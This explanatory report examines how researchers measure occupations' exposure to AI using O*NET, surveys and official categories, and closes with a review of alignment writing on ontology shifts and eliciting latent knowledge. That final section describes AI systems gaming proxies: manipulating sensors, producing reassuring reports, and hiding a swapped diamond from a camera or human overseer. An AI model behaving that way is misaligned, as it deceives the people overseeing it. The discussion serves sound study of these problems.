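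Putka and colleagues note that, among human raters, a nurse may know little about AI, while an AI researcher probably knows little about nursing. Averaging their answers reduces random mistakes but doesn't fill the gaps in what each of them knows. People are also too slow and expensive to rate hundreds of occupations again every year or two.

Test results would be better evidence than opinion, but by one count, existing benchmarks (standard sets of test problems for AI systems) cover only 208 of the 923 occupations that have O\*NET data. For the other 715, researchers have ratings but no test scores to compare them with. A benchmark may also test only a few of an occupation's tasks.

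Inconsistent ratings have also been a problem in building official lists. Henseke and colleagues report that Skills England, a government agency, relied heavily on language models to build the UK Standard Skills Classification, which it released in 2026. Repeated runs of the same prompts gave significantly different scores, so the agency changed its procedure.

### Checking the conversation data against a survey

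For *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed workers nationally between August 2025 and May 2026. They recorded each person's occupation and showed them the ten most important activities that O\*NET lists for it. Workers marked the ones they regularly did, then the ones they used generative AI for.

Bick and colleagues compared the survey answers with published data from conversations with Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot. The correlation between any two of the four sources was at most 0.4. The ten most common tasks made up 46% to 61% of use in the conversation data but 22% in the survey.

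Sorting conversations by activity can credit one occupation with another's work. More than 15% of ChatGPT conversations were classified under "Edit written materials or documents", but only 2.4% of workers are in occupations for which O\*NET lists that activity. Suppose a lawyer pastes in a contract clause and asks for clearer wording. The program that sorts conversations usually has no information about the user's occupation, so it classifies the request as editing, although in O\*NET the work would be part of drafting legal documents. Anyone who then used the data to score occupations would credit editors with the lawyer's work.

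This error arises partly because the sorting program lacks information about the user, and partly because many O\*NET statements combine an activity with its purpose in one occupation. Bick and colleagues suggest that conversation data may fit a list of basic activities, such as writing, better than O\*NET's detailed tasks.

The two sources are not entirely comparable. A person who asks for twenty edits in a day adds twenty conversations to ChatGPT's records but counts as one worker in the survey, so common quick requests will always be more prominent in the conversation data. The survey also took its ten options from O\*NET, so it couldn't record uses of AI in tasks that O\*NET leaves out.

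The survey is still a useful test of exposure scores because it measures AI use without relying on anyone's rating of what AI can do. Exposure explained between 5% and 53% of the differences in AI use between occupations, depending on the score. Clerical workers tended to use AI less than their scores predicted, perhaps because of privacy rules or limited technical skills. In most occupations, fewer than half of workers used AI, so even a perfect score for an occupation would describe many of its workers poorly.

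### Errors that come from the list

Researchers can isolate the list's effect by having the same rater score different task lists. The TaskNet interviews allowed this comparison, and their fuller lists raised some exposure scores and lowered others.

The legal assistants' beta was 3.5 ÷ 8, or 0.44. If interviews revealed another core task that a chatbot could speed up on its own, beta would rise to 5.5 ÷ 10, or 0.55. If the missing task were comforting anxious clients in person, beta would fall to 3.5 ÷ 10, or 0.35. A gap in the list can therefore make a score too low or too high, so researchers can't correct for it by moving every score in the same direction.

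The list also has vague task statements, a fault that can be mistaken for the rater's. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink give the example of drafting correspondence, which is routine for a legal secretary but may be delicate for a chief executive. If a statement doesn't make clear what the work involves, each model has to guess, and different guesses show up as disagreement between raters.

A list of separate tasks also leaves out how tasks depend on each other. *Why hands-on jobs remain less exposed to AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) uses plumbers as an example. Software can answer a customer, suggest causes of a leak and prepare a quote, but somebody still has to reach the pipe and repair it safely. An average over tasks counts the quote as exposed to AI, although preparing it faster doesn't remove the need for a plumber.

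Putka and colleagues object that most studies treat a job as a set of tasks and ignore the other things people do to keep an organisation running, such as helping a colleague who has fallen behind. Psychologists call this contextual performance. Putka and colleagues expect AI to affect it less than it affects tasks, so they think the studies may have overstated how much of a job AI can do.

People who label data for AI systems or rate chatbots' answers have no SOC category, and so no O\*NET task list. The usual method therefore can't produce an exposure score for them, although their work depends on AI more directly than almost anyone's. A coder might put them in an "All Other" category, which has no task list either, or under Data Entry Keyers, which would give them the keyers' scores. Data entry keyers score 76 out of 100 in Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink's index, the highest of all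 894 occupations, because their work follows fixed rules and is easy to check. Judging whether a chatbot's medical advice is sound doesn't follow fixed rules and isn't easy to check.

No change of rater would fix this, because the raters never see a description of the work.

### The US government's exposure categories

For some years, the Bureau of Labor Statistics has used exposure scores to find the occupations that generative AI is most likely to affect. Its slides show that projections staff first used a 2021 index by Felten and colleagues, and later the scores from *GPTs are GPTs*. The 2021 index also draws on O\*NET, but uses its list of 52 abilities instead of its tasks. Online crowd workers judged which abilities were related to each of ten uses of AI, such as speech recognition.

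On 27 August 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics began publishing its own ratings of occupations' exposure to AI. *Employment Projections* (2026) sorts occupations into four categories, from low to very high, based on both theoretical and observed exposure. Nordqvist explains that the Bureau assigns these categories by combining five outside measures, two of which use data from people's interactions with AI systems. Firefighters, dental hygienists and housekeeping cleaners are in the low category, while web developers, customer service representatives and personal financial advisers are in the very high one.

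Because raters disagree, it is sensible to use several measures and report only broad categories, since the ranking of occupations usually varies less than their scores. The low category is probably the most reliable. When the Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, compared seven measures, the results were very consistent in showing that plumbers had little exposure but varied more for occupations near the top. The line between high and very high is therefore less reliable.

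Five measures provide less evidence than five independent ones if they share data. Every measure that uses O\*NET's task lists would be inaccurate for an occupation whose list is incomplete. If Anthropic's observed exposure is one of the two usage measures, GPT-4's labels from 2023 affect it too.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics says in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026) that its categories are not forecasts of job losses. They also don't separate work that AI might do alone from work that it might help people do. In *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, computer and mathematical occupations have the highest average exposure of any major group, at 0.741. But the Bureau expects employment in that group to grow by 7% from 2025 to 2035, compared with 3.5% for the whole economy, as TechInformed reports. If the Bureau is right, a careers adviser who steered students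 away from every highly exposed occupation would steer them away from some growing ones.

### Why researchers keep using O\*NET

The main alternative to O\*NET is the text of job adverts. Putka and colleagues argue that O\*NET is the better source because it collects information from people who do the work and checks it under established procedures. Adverts have no common standard. Employers write them partly to attract applicants, and may leave out the dullest part of a job or list skills they would like but do not require.

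The O\*NET centre commissioned this review, and Lewis works there, so the authors had reasons to favour O\*NET. They concede that job adverts are more current, give more detail and can show how jobs differ within one occupation. They would use adverts too, after filtering out those that aren't proper job descriptions.

O\*NET also lets researchers compare their results. Yin and colleagues could attribute the differences between scores to the raters only because every rater had the same tasks. If each research team had written its own list, nobody could have told whether two studies' results differed because of how they assessed AI or how they described an accountant's work. A common list also makes a study easier to repeat, provided the researchers record which release they used.

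Studies that use the same task list share its gaps. If O\*NET omits a common duty of accountants, every study that relies on its task statements will miss that duty, and the studies' agreement about accountants will look more convincing than it should. Comparing several O\*NET studies is a good way to find raters' errors, but researchers are more likely to find errors in O\*NET itself by using a separate source, as the TaskNet interviewers did.

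Putka and colleagues recommend that O\*NET consider 16 AI measures of its own. Most would come in pairs, one for work that AI could do without human approval and one for work in which it would assist a person. Several language models would do the rating, and the spread between their answers would indicate how uncertain each score was. O\*NET would avoid relying on data from AI companies, which have no obligation to keep supplying it. Some measures would rate the job as a whole, to account for tasks that depend on each other. These changes would reduce or reveal many rater errors, but most of the measures would still be based on O\*NET's descriptions of the work.

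## When AI changes the work the categories describe

Exposure scores are based on a fixed list of tasks, but tasks change once people start using AI at work. AI systems now write much of the code in software development, so a developer may take on new tasks, such as checking that code, while keeping the same job title. Some developers may move into work different enough to be a new occupation, such as supervising a team of AI agents all day. Other tasks, such as typing out routine code, may disappear. Only some of these changes show up in official records.

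### New tasks and vanished tasks

An occupational list won't show a new task if an old task statement is broad enough to cover it. In June 2026, O\*NET listed 17 tasks for Software Developers, an occupation with almost 1.7 million employees in 2024, and none of them mentioned AI. One was "Modify existing software to correct errors", which covers repairing AI-written code as well as code written by colleagues. O\*NET's February 2026 list of new and revised tasks had no entry for software developers.

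An occupation's task statements can stay accurate while people divide their time among the tasks very differently. In *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, Freund and Mann (2025) model an economy in which a worker has to do every task in an occupation. When a machine takes over one task, the worker spreads the freed time across the others in proportion to the time each already took. Suppose a developer spends 40% of the week writing code, 20% reviewing and testing, 25% talking to customers and colleagues, and 15% on design. If AI takes over all the coding, reviewing and testing rise to 33%, talking to 42% and design to 25%.

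More of the time AI frees may go to checking its work. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) recorded the screens of 48 freelancers doing realistic computer tasks with whatever software they liked. About a quarter of the activities involved AI tools. Using AI to help with steps of a normal routine made people 24.3% faster, but handing the work over to it made them 17.7% slower, largely because they had to verify and debug the results. AI systems have improved a great deal since, so the slowdown may have gone, but someone still has to decide whether to trust the results.

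Freund and Mann's estimates suggest that workers in the same occupation can fare very differently. In the most exposed office occupations, people who are best at the automated task leave and lose pay, while those who are better at dealing with customers stay and gain. If developers followed this pattern, the average wage for Software Developers might barely move, because it would combine both groups. These are projections from a model, but Freund and Mann cite a similar historical case. Weavers kept working in large numbers after the power loom arrived, and spent more of their time fixing mechanical problems and looking after several looms.

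A task can stay on a list for years after workers stop doing it. A developer responsible for status reports may still tell O\*NET that preparing them is an important and frequent task, even if an AI system drafts every one. O\*NET keeps a newly added task if at least 25% of the people surveyed call it relevant (Lewis, Gregory and Morris, 2025, *Adding Drone-Specific Tasks to the O\*NET Database*). If it applies the same rule to old tasks, a task that three-quarters of developers had given up could remain on the list.

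Job titles are an unreliable sign of a new occupation. Facilities Dive reports that, according to research by the job site Indeed, the number of US professions with "artificial intelligence" in advert titles had more than tripled since 2022. Several of these jobs have existed for decades, and employers added the term because the work now involves using AI. Conversely, a person whose title is still "software engineer" may do nothing but supervise AI agents.

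### New work since 1940

Job titles are more useful when compared over a long period. The US Census Bureau publishes an index that matches many thousands of job titles to occupation codes, and updates it by reviewing census and survey answers. In *New Frontiers*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) compared successive editions from 1940 to 2018. They counted a title as new if it was missing from the previous edition and didn't just reword an old title. "Artificial intelligence specialist" was new in the 2000 edition, and "technician, wind turbine" in the 2010 edition.

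"New Frontiers: The Origins and Content of New Work, 1940–2018" estimates that about 60% of US employment in 2018, and 74% among professionals, was in job titles that did not exist in 1940. Job titles are more detailed than occupation codes, so tracking them can identify new work even when the codes stay the same.

The index doesn't show how many people hold each title, so the method estimates employment in new work from the share of titles that are new. If an occupation had 50,000 workers and 20 of its 100 titles were new, the method would assign 10,000 people to new work. That would be far too many if only 500 people held the new titles.

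Timing is a bigger problem for anyone studying AI, because the method dates new work from the edition of the index in which its title first appears, and people may have been doing the work for years by then. According to *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026), titles added during the 1980s accounted for 3.8% of work in 1990, and titles added during the 1990s accounted for 11.4% in 2000. This looks like a delayed response to the personal computer, which reached the mass market in 1977, but it could also mean that the Bureau added titles more thoroughly in the 1990s. In 1950 the figure was 26.7%, partly because the Bureau had reorganised the index.

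An earlier study by the economist Jeffrey Lin compared different catalogues and found the opposite trend, with new work falling from 8.2% of employment in 1990 to 4.4% in 2000. The long-run finding that much of today's work is new probably holds, since it doesn't depend on which decade a title belongs to, but the figures for single decades are much less reliable. The method would miss people who supervise AI agents until the Bureau listed their title in an edition of the index. It would never detect a change in a software developer's tasks if the job title stayed the same.

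### Why job losses can appear before new jobs

Esposito and Zhang argue that payroll statistics record lost jobs sooner than new work. An established software company already has customers, so it can use AI to answer support requests and cut paid hours as soon as the system works well enough. Someone who uses AI to start a company still has to finish the product, find buyers and hire people. Until then the founder does much of the work, and those hours don't appear on a payroll. Both authors work for micro1, a company that recruits people to help train AI models, so they have an interest in showing that AI creates work.

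Part of their evidence comes from the spread of computers. Between 1982 and 1998, new US firms added an average of 2.78 million jobs a year, while existing firms lost almost a million on balance. These figures alone show little about computers, because they include new firms of every kind, such as bakeries.

A comparison between industries is more relevant. It measures each industry's exposure to automation by the patents related to its occupations. By 1982, in industries one standard deviation more exposed than average, employment at firms founded before 1977 had fallen behind by about five percentage points of the industry's 1978 employment. By 1998, employment at newer firms in those industries was ahead by about six points, but the standard error was seven. The early losses are fairly well established, but the later gains may be due to chance.

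Esposito and Zhang then simulate a 50% improvement in AI's efficiency. If every company benefited at once, paid hours would fall by 4.6% immediately and take about three years to recover. If the improvement spread over seven years, hours would fall by at most 0.23% and recover after about seven years. When they assume that statistics record new work one to three years late on average, that 0.23% fall appears as 0.6% to 1.0%, and the recovery can seem to take almost twelve years.

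Payroll data on AI don't yet show this pattern. Among 72 industries, those more exposed to AI had neither clearly larger job losses at existing workplaces nor more jobs at new ones up to the first quarter of 2026. Esposito and Zhang acknowledge that their model predicts this result, but that it would also appear if AI had no effect. Other studies they cite find that AI has increased the creation of new companies by 10% to 20% in the industries where it is most useful to founders, but those studies count businesses and applications to start them, many of which may never lead to any hiring.

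Besides late recording, the code assigned to the new work can also cause errors. If AI eliminates 30 of 100 developer jobs and creates 20 jobs supervising agents, the true net loss is ten jobs.

| How the 20 new jobs enter the records | Software Developers | Computer Occupations, All Other | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under the old code | −10 | 0 | A small loss and no new work |
| In the residual category | −30 | +20 | A large loss and growth in unnamed work |
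| As contract work that employer surveys miss | −30 | 0 | A large loss with nothing to offset it |

Only the last row overstates the total loss. In the first row the total is right, but the record shows neither the 30 lost jobs nor the 20 new ones, so it would reassure someone who should be planning retraining.

The last row could apply to work that AI creates directly. People who write and grade training material for AI models are almost all contractors. Esposito and Zhang cite a newspaper report that one company was paying about 30,000 of them a total of more than $4 million a day. They estimate that this work amounts to tens of thousands of full-time jobs, which is small compared with total payroll employment but large for an occupation with no code.

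### Looping effects

So far, this report has described work changing without any influence from the categories. The philosopher Ian Hacking, in *The Looping Effects of Human Kinds* (1995), argued that classifying people can change them. Unlike quarks, people can learn how others classify them and behave differently as a result. If enough of them do, the old description no longer fits and experts have to revise it. Hacking called this a looping effect. One of his main examples was the diagnosis of multiple personality. As it spread in the United States, patients learned what doctors expected of people with the condition, their symptoms changed, and doctors revised their account of it.

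Occupation codes seem unlikely to change how people work, because few workers know their own code. Emergency call-takers do know theirs and campaign against it, but there is no sign that the code has changed how they answer calls.

O\*NET's descriptions are more likely to change the work through employers and careers services. O\*NET supplies its data directly to more than 6,700 users, some of whom build careers websites and other software. If an employer writes an advert from O\*NET's description of software developers, applicants will stress the skills the advert mentions. The employer may also hire and train people to match, which would move the work towards the description.

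In February 2026, O\*NET used employers' adverts to update the job titles it lists for 635 occupations. Some of those adverts may have taken their wording from O\*NET, or from an AI system trained on it, in which case O\*NET would partly be collecting its own earlier text. This effect is weaker than Hacking's, because the descriptions could circulate like this without the work changing. The size of either effect is unknown.

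### Predictions that change what they predict

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give a mathematical account of a related problem. A prediction is performative if using it changes the outcome. Let θ stand for a model's settings and D(θ) for the data that arise once people use that model. The model's performative risk is its average error on the data it helps to produce:

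PR(θ) = average error of θ on data from D(θ)

A model is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data its own use produces. Its developers could collect those data, train again and get the same model. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk, which is a model's expected loss on the data its own use produces. The stable and optimal models can differ.

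Suppose a careers service gives every software developer the same forecast probability θ of moving into supervising AI agents. A higher forecast encourages developers to take a course and apply, so the true probability is 0.2 + 0.5θ. The service scores itself by squared error, (θ − y)², where y is 1 if a developer moves and 0 if not.

If the service first forecasts that no developers will move, 20% do. It retrains and forecasts 20%, and 30% move. The next forecasts are 30%, 35% and 37.5%, and they approach 40%. A forecast of 40% is stable because 40% of developers then move. The average error at that point is 0.24.

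The average error for a forecast θ is 0.2 + 0.1θ, which is lowest when θ is 0. The service would therefore get its best score by telling everyone they had no chance, because fewer people would then move and this way of scoring gives a lower error for rare events. A low error doesn't show that a forecast is good for the people it concerns, because the score leaves out their interests.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining leads to a stable point if the data respond weakly enough to the model and the error function is smooth and has the right curvature. In the example, raising the forecast by one point raises the outcome by half a point, so each round of retraining halves the forecast's distance from the stable point. If the outcome rose by more than one point, each round would move the forecast further away.

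### The undercounting loop

An AI system that assigns occupation codes could produce a feedback loop without changing anyone's work. It would need to change only the records:

1. A new kind of work appears for which the official list has no category.
2. An AI coder limited to the list gives each of those jobs an existing code.
3. Agencies and researchers count people by code, so the new work has no figure of its own.
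4. The committee that revises the list wants evidence that the work is distinct and that surveys can measure it.
5. Without a figure, a proposal for a new category lacks support and fails.
6. The list stays the same, and the next AI coder files the work as before.

The first three steps follow from how closed lists work, and they apply to human coders as much as to AI ones. Esposito and Zhang likewise expect new activities to show up first in residual categories or under familiar professional titles.

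The loop would be harder to escape if developers trained each AI coder on the previous one's output. Suppose the list did have a code for agent supervisors, 10% of software jobs belonged under it, and the AI coder never used it at first. In each round, developers retrain the coder on records, 90% of them labelled by its previous version and 10% by careful human coders. If the coder learns to use each code as often as its training records do, it will assign this one to 1% of software jobs after one round and 6.5% after ten. If all the labels came from the AI coder, it would never use the code, and it would be stable in Perdomo and colleagues' sense.

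A small amount of human coding therefore solves the problem eventually, but only if the official list has a code for the work. Otherwise, human coders have to use the wrong codes too, and the evidence has to come from outside the coded data.

Public comment is one such source, so the fifth step is too strong. People who propose an occupation supply their own estimate of the number of workers, perhaps from job adverts or a survey of employers, so they don't need an official figure first. Data scientists got a code in the 2018 edition, along with 69 other new occupations, although coders had previously filed data scientists under other headings.

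But someone has to write a proposal, and people who supervise AI agents may be spread over many industries, work on contract and have no professional body. If nobody makes their case in the current revision, the next planned one is ten years later. The loop is therefore more likely to delay a category than to prevent it, and the delay is probably longest for poorly organised workers.

Job adverts can also reveal new kinds of work, as long as somebody keeps their wording. Rawat found possible new occupations by searching the adverts that a clustering program had set aside, a method that doesn't depend on anyone's codes. Meisenbacher and colleagues instead processed 155 million adverts into billions of data points, each coded to an element that O\*NET already has. Data like this can quickly show that employers want more of a known skill, but an advert for agent supervision would only add to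 the counts for the nearest existing elements.

AI could still make the loop worse than it was with human coders. A person who meets an unfamiliar job title may ask a colleague, and the Census Bureau's index grows because staff review what people wrote. An AI coder can process thousands of such answers without flagging any. If agencies then stopped reviewing the answers, they would lose their own early evidence of new work, and so would researchers who use the index as Autor and colleagues did. Nobody appears to have measured whether this is happening.

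### AI's part in writing O\*NET

Another loop is possible because researchers use O\*NET's lists to measure AI, and O\*NET now uses AI to produce some of its content.

Tasks involving drones are the clearest case. Lewis and colleagues gave GPT-4 the title, description and task list of each of 923 occupations and asked for additional tasks, with a focus on new developments. It returned 9,366 suggestions, about ten per occupation, for less than $40. The team kept the 103 suggestions related to drones, and two analysts cut 41 of these after a review. Twelve specialists in drone technology then rated 56 of the remaining 62 relevant to current work. O\*NET published 53 new tasks and two revised ones, and will ask workers about them in later surveys.

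The specialists knew about drones, but they were not a sample of the surveyors, foresters and photographers whose work the statements describe. They may have known more about what drones could do in these occupations than about how many people used them, so the later surveys are an important check.

The method can also miss new work. OpenAI trained this version of GPT-4 mostly on text from before the autumn of 2021. The model could suggest drone tasks because people had been writing about drones for years, but it could not have suggested checking the output of AI coding agents, which hardly existed then. A newer model would cover more recent work, but only work that somebody had already described.

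Other parts of O\*NET rely on AI more heavily. In *Using a Hybrid Artificial Intelligence-Expert Method to Develop Work Style Ratings*, Putka, Liu and colleagues (2025) had language models use O\*NET's published text to rate how much 21 personality tendencies, such as attention to detail, matter in each occupation. They compared the models' ratings with experts' ratings for a sample of occupations. Their stated aim was to "minimize or eliminate" the need to ask workers, experts or analysts for these ratings in future. In *Using a Hybrid Artificial Intelligence-Expert Method to Develop Basic Interest Ratings*, Liu, Putka and colleagues (2026) used a similar method for the kinds of activity that people in each occupation are likely to enjoy.

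| Part of O\*NET | Source of the latest update | Occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings of tasks | Workers and experts | 205 |
| Drone tasks | GPT-4's suggestions, reviewed by analysts and drone specialists | 55 |
| Work styles | Language models, with expert ratings as a check | 891 |
| Broad vocational interests | Machine learning and experts | 871 |
| Job titles, February 2026 | Employers' adverts | 635 |

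The loop still has little effect on exposure scores, where it matters most. These scores rely mainly on task statements, and the 55 drone statements equal about 0.3% of the 18,838 in the current release. Personality and interest ratings don't enter the usual scores. McKay and colleagues had a model label the publications in O\*NET's reference list, but those labels don't affect measures of AI.

However, dates in the database are already harder to interpret. O\*NET's *Updates* page for aerospace engineering technicians lists the source of their tasks as AI and experts, with a date of 2025. That entry probably reflects a single new drone task, since the data on their work activities came from workers in 2019. A researcher who wanted only recent descriptions might wrongly include the whole task list.

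If O\*NET accepted AI-suggested tasks on every topic, those tasks could change exposure scores just as tasks found in interviews can. Suppose O\*NET's 17 tasks for software developers had an average exposure of 0.6, and one model suggested ten more tasks that another model rated fully exposed. If all the tasks had equal weight, the occupation's score would rise to 0.75 even though nobody's work had changed.

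A gap shared by several models would be harder to find than a shift like this. Language models learn mostly from text, so they are likely to miss duties that people seldom write down, such as persuading a colleague to fix a fault before a release. A model that helped to write the list might omit such a duty, and a model that rated the list would then not rate it. Freund and Mann also used a language model to estimate how much time workers in each occupation spend on their tasks, though they checked its estimates against workers' time diaries. If models supplied the tasks, the time shares and the ratings, all three could omit the same duties.

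Worker surveys interrupt this loop because a developer can write in a task that no model suggested. Workers and experts still supplied the task ratings in the August 2026 release, which also added or updated emerging tasks for 49 occupations. O\*NET's *hasEmergingTask* file now links 338 emerging tasks to occupations. Most entries in the earlier February list came from workers or experts.

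## Changes of ontology in alignment theory

The SOC committee can add a category and O\*NET can add a task, but the targets others have set are still stated in the old terms. If a government has promised to keep the number of translators steady, someone has to decide what the promise means once translators do different work.

AI alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, have written about a general form of this problem since at least 2011. They use "ontology" to mean the kinds of things assumed to exist in a system's description of the world or in the statement of a goal. The problem arises when people state a goal in one ontology and the system comes to describe the world in another.

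Occupation codes are a small example of a changing ontology that anyone can inspect, because the editions are public and dated. An AI system's ontology is usually implicit in its learned parameters, so it can change without anyone announcing it.

### Translating a goal into a new model

Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) uses the term "ontological crisis" for what happens when an AI system replaces its model of the world and its goal was defined in terms of the old one. The paper's example is a system that knows only classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature. Its programmers defined temperature by the movement of atoms. If the system switches to a quantum model, in which atoms are not basic objects, it is no longer obvious how to apply the goal.

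Programmers could avoid the crisis by defining the goal in terms of sensor readings, which stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because a reading is only a proxy for what people want, and the system may learn to manipulate the sensor.

He proposes a translation function, φ, that matches each state in the new model to one or more states in the old one. If *U* gives the value of every old state, then the value of a new state *s* is *U*(φ(*s*)). When *s* matches several old states with different probabilities, its value is the average of theirs, weighted by those probabilities.

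De Blanc chooses φ to be the translation that best lets each model simulate the other. A program takes a state in the new model, translates it into the old one, predicts the effect of an action there and translates the result back. This result should be as close as possible to the new model's own prediction. The program also checks the reverse direction and compares the observations the two models predict for the system.

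He tested this on a corridor. The system believes the corridor has four squares, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. The table shows the best translation the program found in ten runs, with values for de Blanc's goal and for a second goal added for comparison.

| New square | Matching old square | Value if the goal is the right-hand end | Value if the goal is old square 2 |
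|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 (about 50%) or 3 (about 50%) | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The translation works well for the right-hand end, which looks different from the other squares in both models. With the second goal, the new middle square gets half credit, and it is hard to say whether the person who set the goal would agree.

A crosswalk with probabilities is the same kind of translation. Suppose a company promised to keep 80 systems developers and now has 200 people under the 2018 SOC code that covers both systems and application developers. If the crosswalk gives each of them a 40% chance of being a systems developer, the translated count is 80 and the company seems to have kept its promise. The count would still be 80 if the company had replaced every systems developer with an application developer.

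De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc. It applies only to models that have finitely many states and share the same sensors and actions, and it is too slow for large ones. It also compares states only by how they behave, ignoring their labels. That is sensible for corridors, but some promises about occupations may depend on the label.

### Finding diamonds in an unfamiliar model

The ontology identification problem is how to specify a goal so that a system can find the things the goal refers to in its model of the world, whatever form that model takes. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an entry in an online reference work on alignment, illustrates it with a machine that has unlimited computing power and the goal of making as much diamond as possible. Diamond consists of carbon atoms each bonded to four other carbon atoms, but the programmers may not know what carbon ultimately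 consists of, or how the machine's model represents it.

Suppose the programmers know only the physics of 1900 and build a machine that can consider only universes made of classical atoms. When the machine sees experimental results that require quantum physics, its simplest available explanation is that it is inside a classical universe containing an enormous computer, which simulates quantum physics and controls what the machine's camera shows. It would therefore try to make diamonds in the imagined universe outside the computer. Its predictions would be accurate, so testing them would not reveal that it was no longer trying to make the diamonds its programmers meant.

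People would expect the machine to conclude that a carbon atom is a nucleus with six protons, and carry on. Arbital calls this step utility rebinding and reports no known formula for it. The step can also involve a value judgement. Once the machine's model includes neutrons, it can distinguish ordinary carbon from carbon-14, which is heavier but forms the same bonds. The original goal doesn't settle whether carbon-14 counts. Arbital compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person. Biologists could describe a chimpanzee's brain in full without settling how much people should care about the chimpanzee.

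A commenter on the entry objects that the problem arises only because the example relies on a hand-written definition of diamond, which nobody would use to build a useful system. The commenter argues that a system that had learned from experience what diamonds are could use the same learning to recognise them under a new theory of physics.

This objection has held up well against the story of the simulated universe, since today's language models learned about carbon from text and can explain that its nucleus has six protons. It answers the carbon-14 question less well. If every past example of carbon was also an example of carbon-12, a system can't learn from those examples which of the two the programmers wanted.

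### Goals that come apart

Stuart Armstrong calls this kind of failure model splintering, in which a concept that works in one model of the world breaks down or becomes ambiguous in a better one. In his formal version, a model consists of a set of features, a range of situations in which it applies, and probabilities that connect the features. A second model refines the first if it covers the same situations at least as well, often by adding features.

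To carry a goal into the refined model, the system needs a new rule that gives the same results as the old goal in all the old situations. There are always many such rules, including arbitrary ones such as "count every translator except Anna Smith", so Armstrong considers only simple rules. The goal splinters if no simple rule fits, or if several fit but give different results in new situations. New detail is often harmless. If employers began recording what time translators start work, nobody would need to rethink who is a translator.

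Armstrong uses the term "concept extrapolation" for extending a concept from one model to the next, and "value extrapolation" when the concept is a goal. He suggests that a system should ask people for guidance when the simple rules start to give different answers, and act more cautiously until it has a reply. It should also compare each new rule with the original examples, not just with the previous rule, because a series of small, reasonable steps could lead to a rule that the original examples don't support.

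### An instruction to keep translators employed

Suppose a ministry gives an AI system control of a budget for training and wage subsidies, with the instruction "keep employment of translators stable". At the time, the country has 10,000 translators. All of them have that job title, all of them write translations, and all of them help people to read reliable texts in their own language. Some years later, AI systems write most first drafts, and the work has split up:

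| Workers | Number | Job title "translator" | Write translations themselves | Give readers reliable texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literary and legal translators | 3,000 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Translators who correct AI drafts | 4,000 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Translators who write examples to train AI models | 2,000 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Copywriters who rewrite adverts in another language | 1,000 | No | Yes | Yes |
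| Auditors of translation software | 3,000 | No | No | Yes |

The system can extend the word "translator" by name, by tasks or by purpose:

- **By name**, there are 9,000 translators, which is 1,000 too few. The cheapest remedy is to pay companies to change the job title of 1,000 auditors. Nobody's work would change.
- **By tasks**, there are 6,000, which is 4,000 too few. The system should subsidise translation without AI drafts, even if this makes translations slower and more expensive.
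- **By purpose**, there are 11,000, which is 1,000 too many. The system should spend nothing, and might even cut training places.

All three rules gave the same answer in every year before AI drafting spread, so more historical data would not help the system choose between them.

A cautious system could look for an action that lowers none of the three counts. Retraining 1,000 auditors as legal translators would raise the count by name to 10,000 and the count by tasks to 7,000, and leave the count by purpose at 11,000. But the action is safe only by those counts. The auditors might not want to move, and companies might need them where they are.

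The ministry may also have meant something that none of the rules measures. If it was worried that people who had spent years studying languages might lose their income, the system should follow the original 10,000 people, including any who now drive taxis.

### What a goal refers to

John Wentworth's essay *The Pointers Problem* gives a reason why it is hard to resolve this by studying the ministry's behaviour. People mostly care about things they infer rather than observe directly, such as whether a stranger is happy. In statistical terms these are latent variables, which exist in a person's model of the world and may correspond to nothing outside it. Someone may sincerely want ghosts to be happy, and an AI system trying to help would have to decide what to do if there are no ghosts.

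People also want things to be true, not just to believe them. A minister who wants translators to have secure careers wants more than a report saying they do. But if the system learns the minister's wishes by asking for reactions to reports, it may learn to produce reassuring reports.

According to Wentworth, an AI system that uses the person's model may make wrong predictions, but if it uses its own better model, the things the person cares about may not be defined there. For the ministry, using the person's model means planning as if translators still wrote everything themselves, while using the system's model means having no category for "translator".

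The essay treats a person as an ideal reasoner with a fixed goal, which makes the problem look simpler than it is. A real minister might have had no view on the 3,000 auditors before being asked about them.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes a case in which an AI system's model contains a fact that people want to know. The system guards a diamond in a vault. One part, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after each possible plan, and people approve the plans whose forecasts look good. A plan that swaps the diamond for a fake could look perfect on camera. The predictor's internal calculations would probably include the swap, so the researchers want to train a second part, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

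People can check the reporter's answers only in easy cases, and two very different reporters would do equally well on those. The direct translator finds the diamond's position in the predictor's model and converts it into words such as "in the vault" or "out of the country". The human simulator predicts what a person watching the video would believe. Their answers differ only when the video would mislead that person, which is when an honest answer matters most.

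Christiano and colleagues show why penalising complicated reporters during training may fail to favour the direct translator. The idea behind the penalty is that simulating a person's whole view of the world sounds harder than looking up one fact. But the translation becomes more complicated as the predictor's model grows and resembles a person's less, while simulating a person stays equally complicated.

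A program that assigns occupation codes is meant to be a human simulator, since its job is to imitate a trained coder. But the number of people who can make a living from translating, like the diamond's position, doesn't depend on what anyone believes. If a developer trained a reporter on official codes and then asked it about people's livelihoods, it would answer as a trained coder would.

The direct translator also works only if the predictor's model contains something to translate. Christiano and colleagues think a mismatch over basic physics is unlikely. They consider a model that predicts social trends without representing individuals' beliefs. They worry most about models whose internal categories match no idea that people have. A model could similarly forecast payrolls from companies' software spending and contain nothing that corresponds to an occupation.

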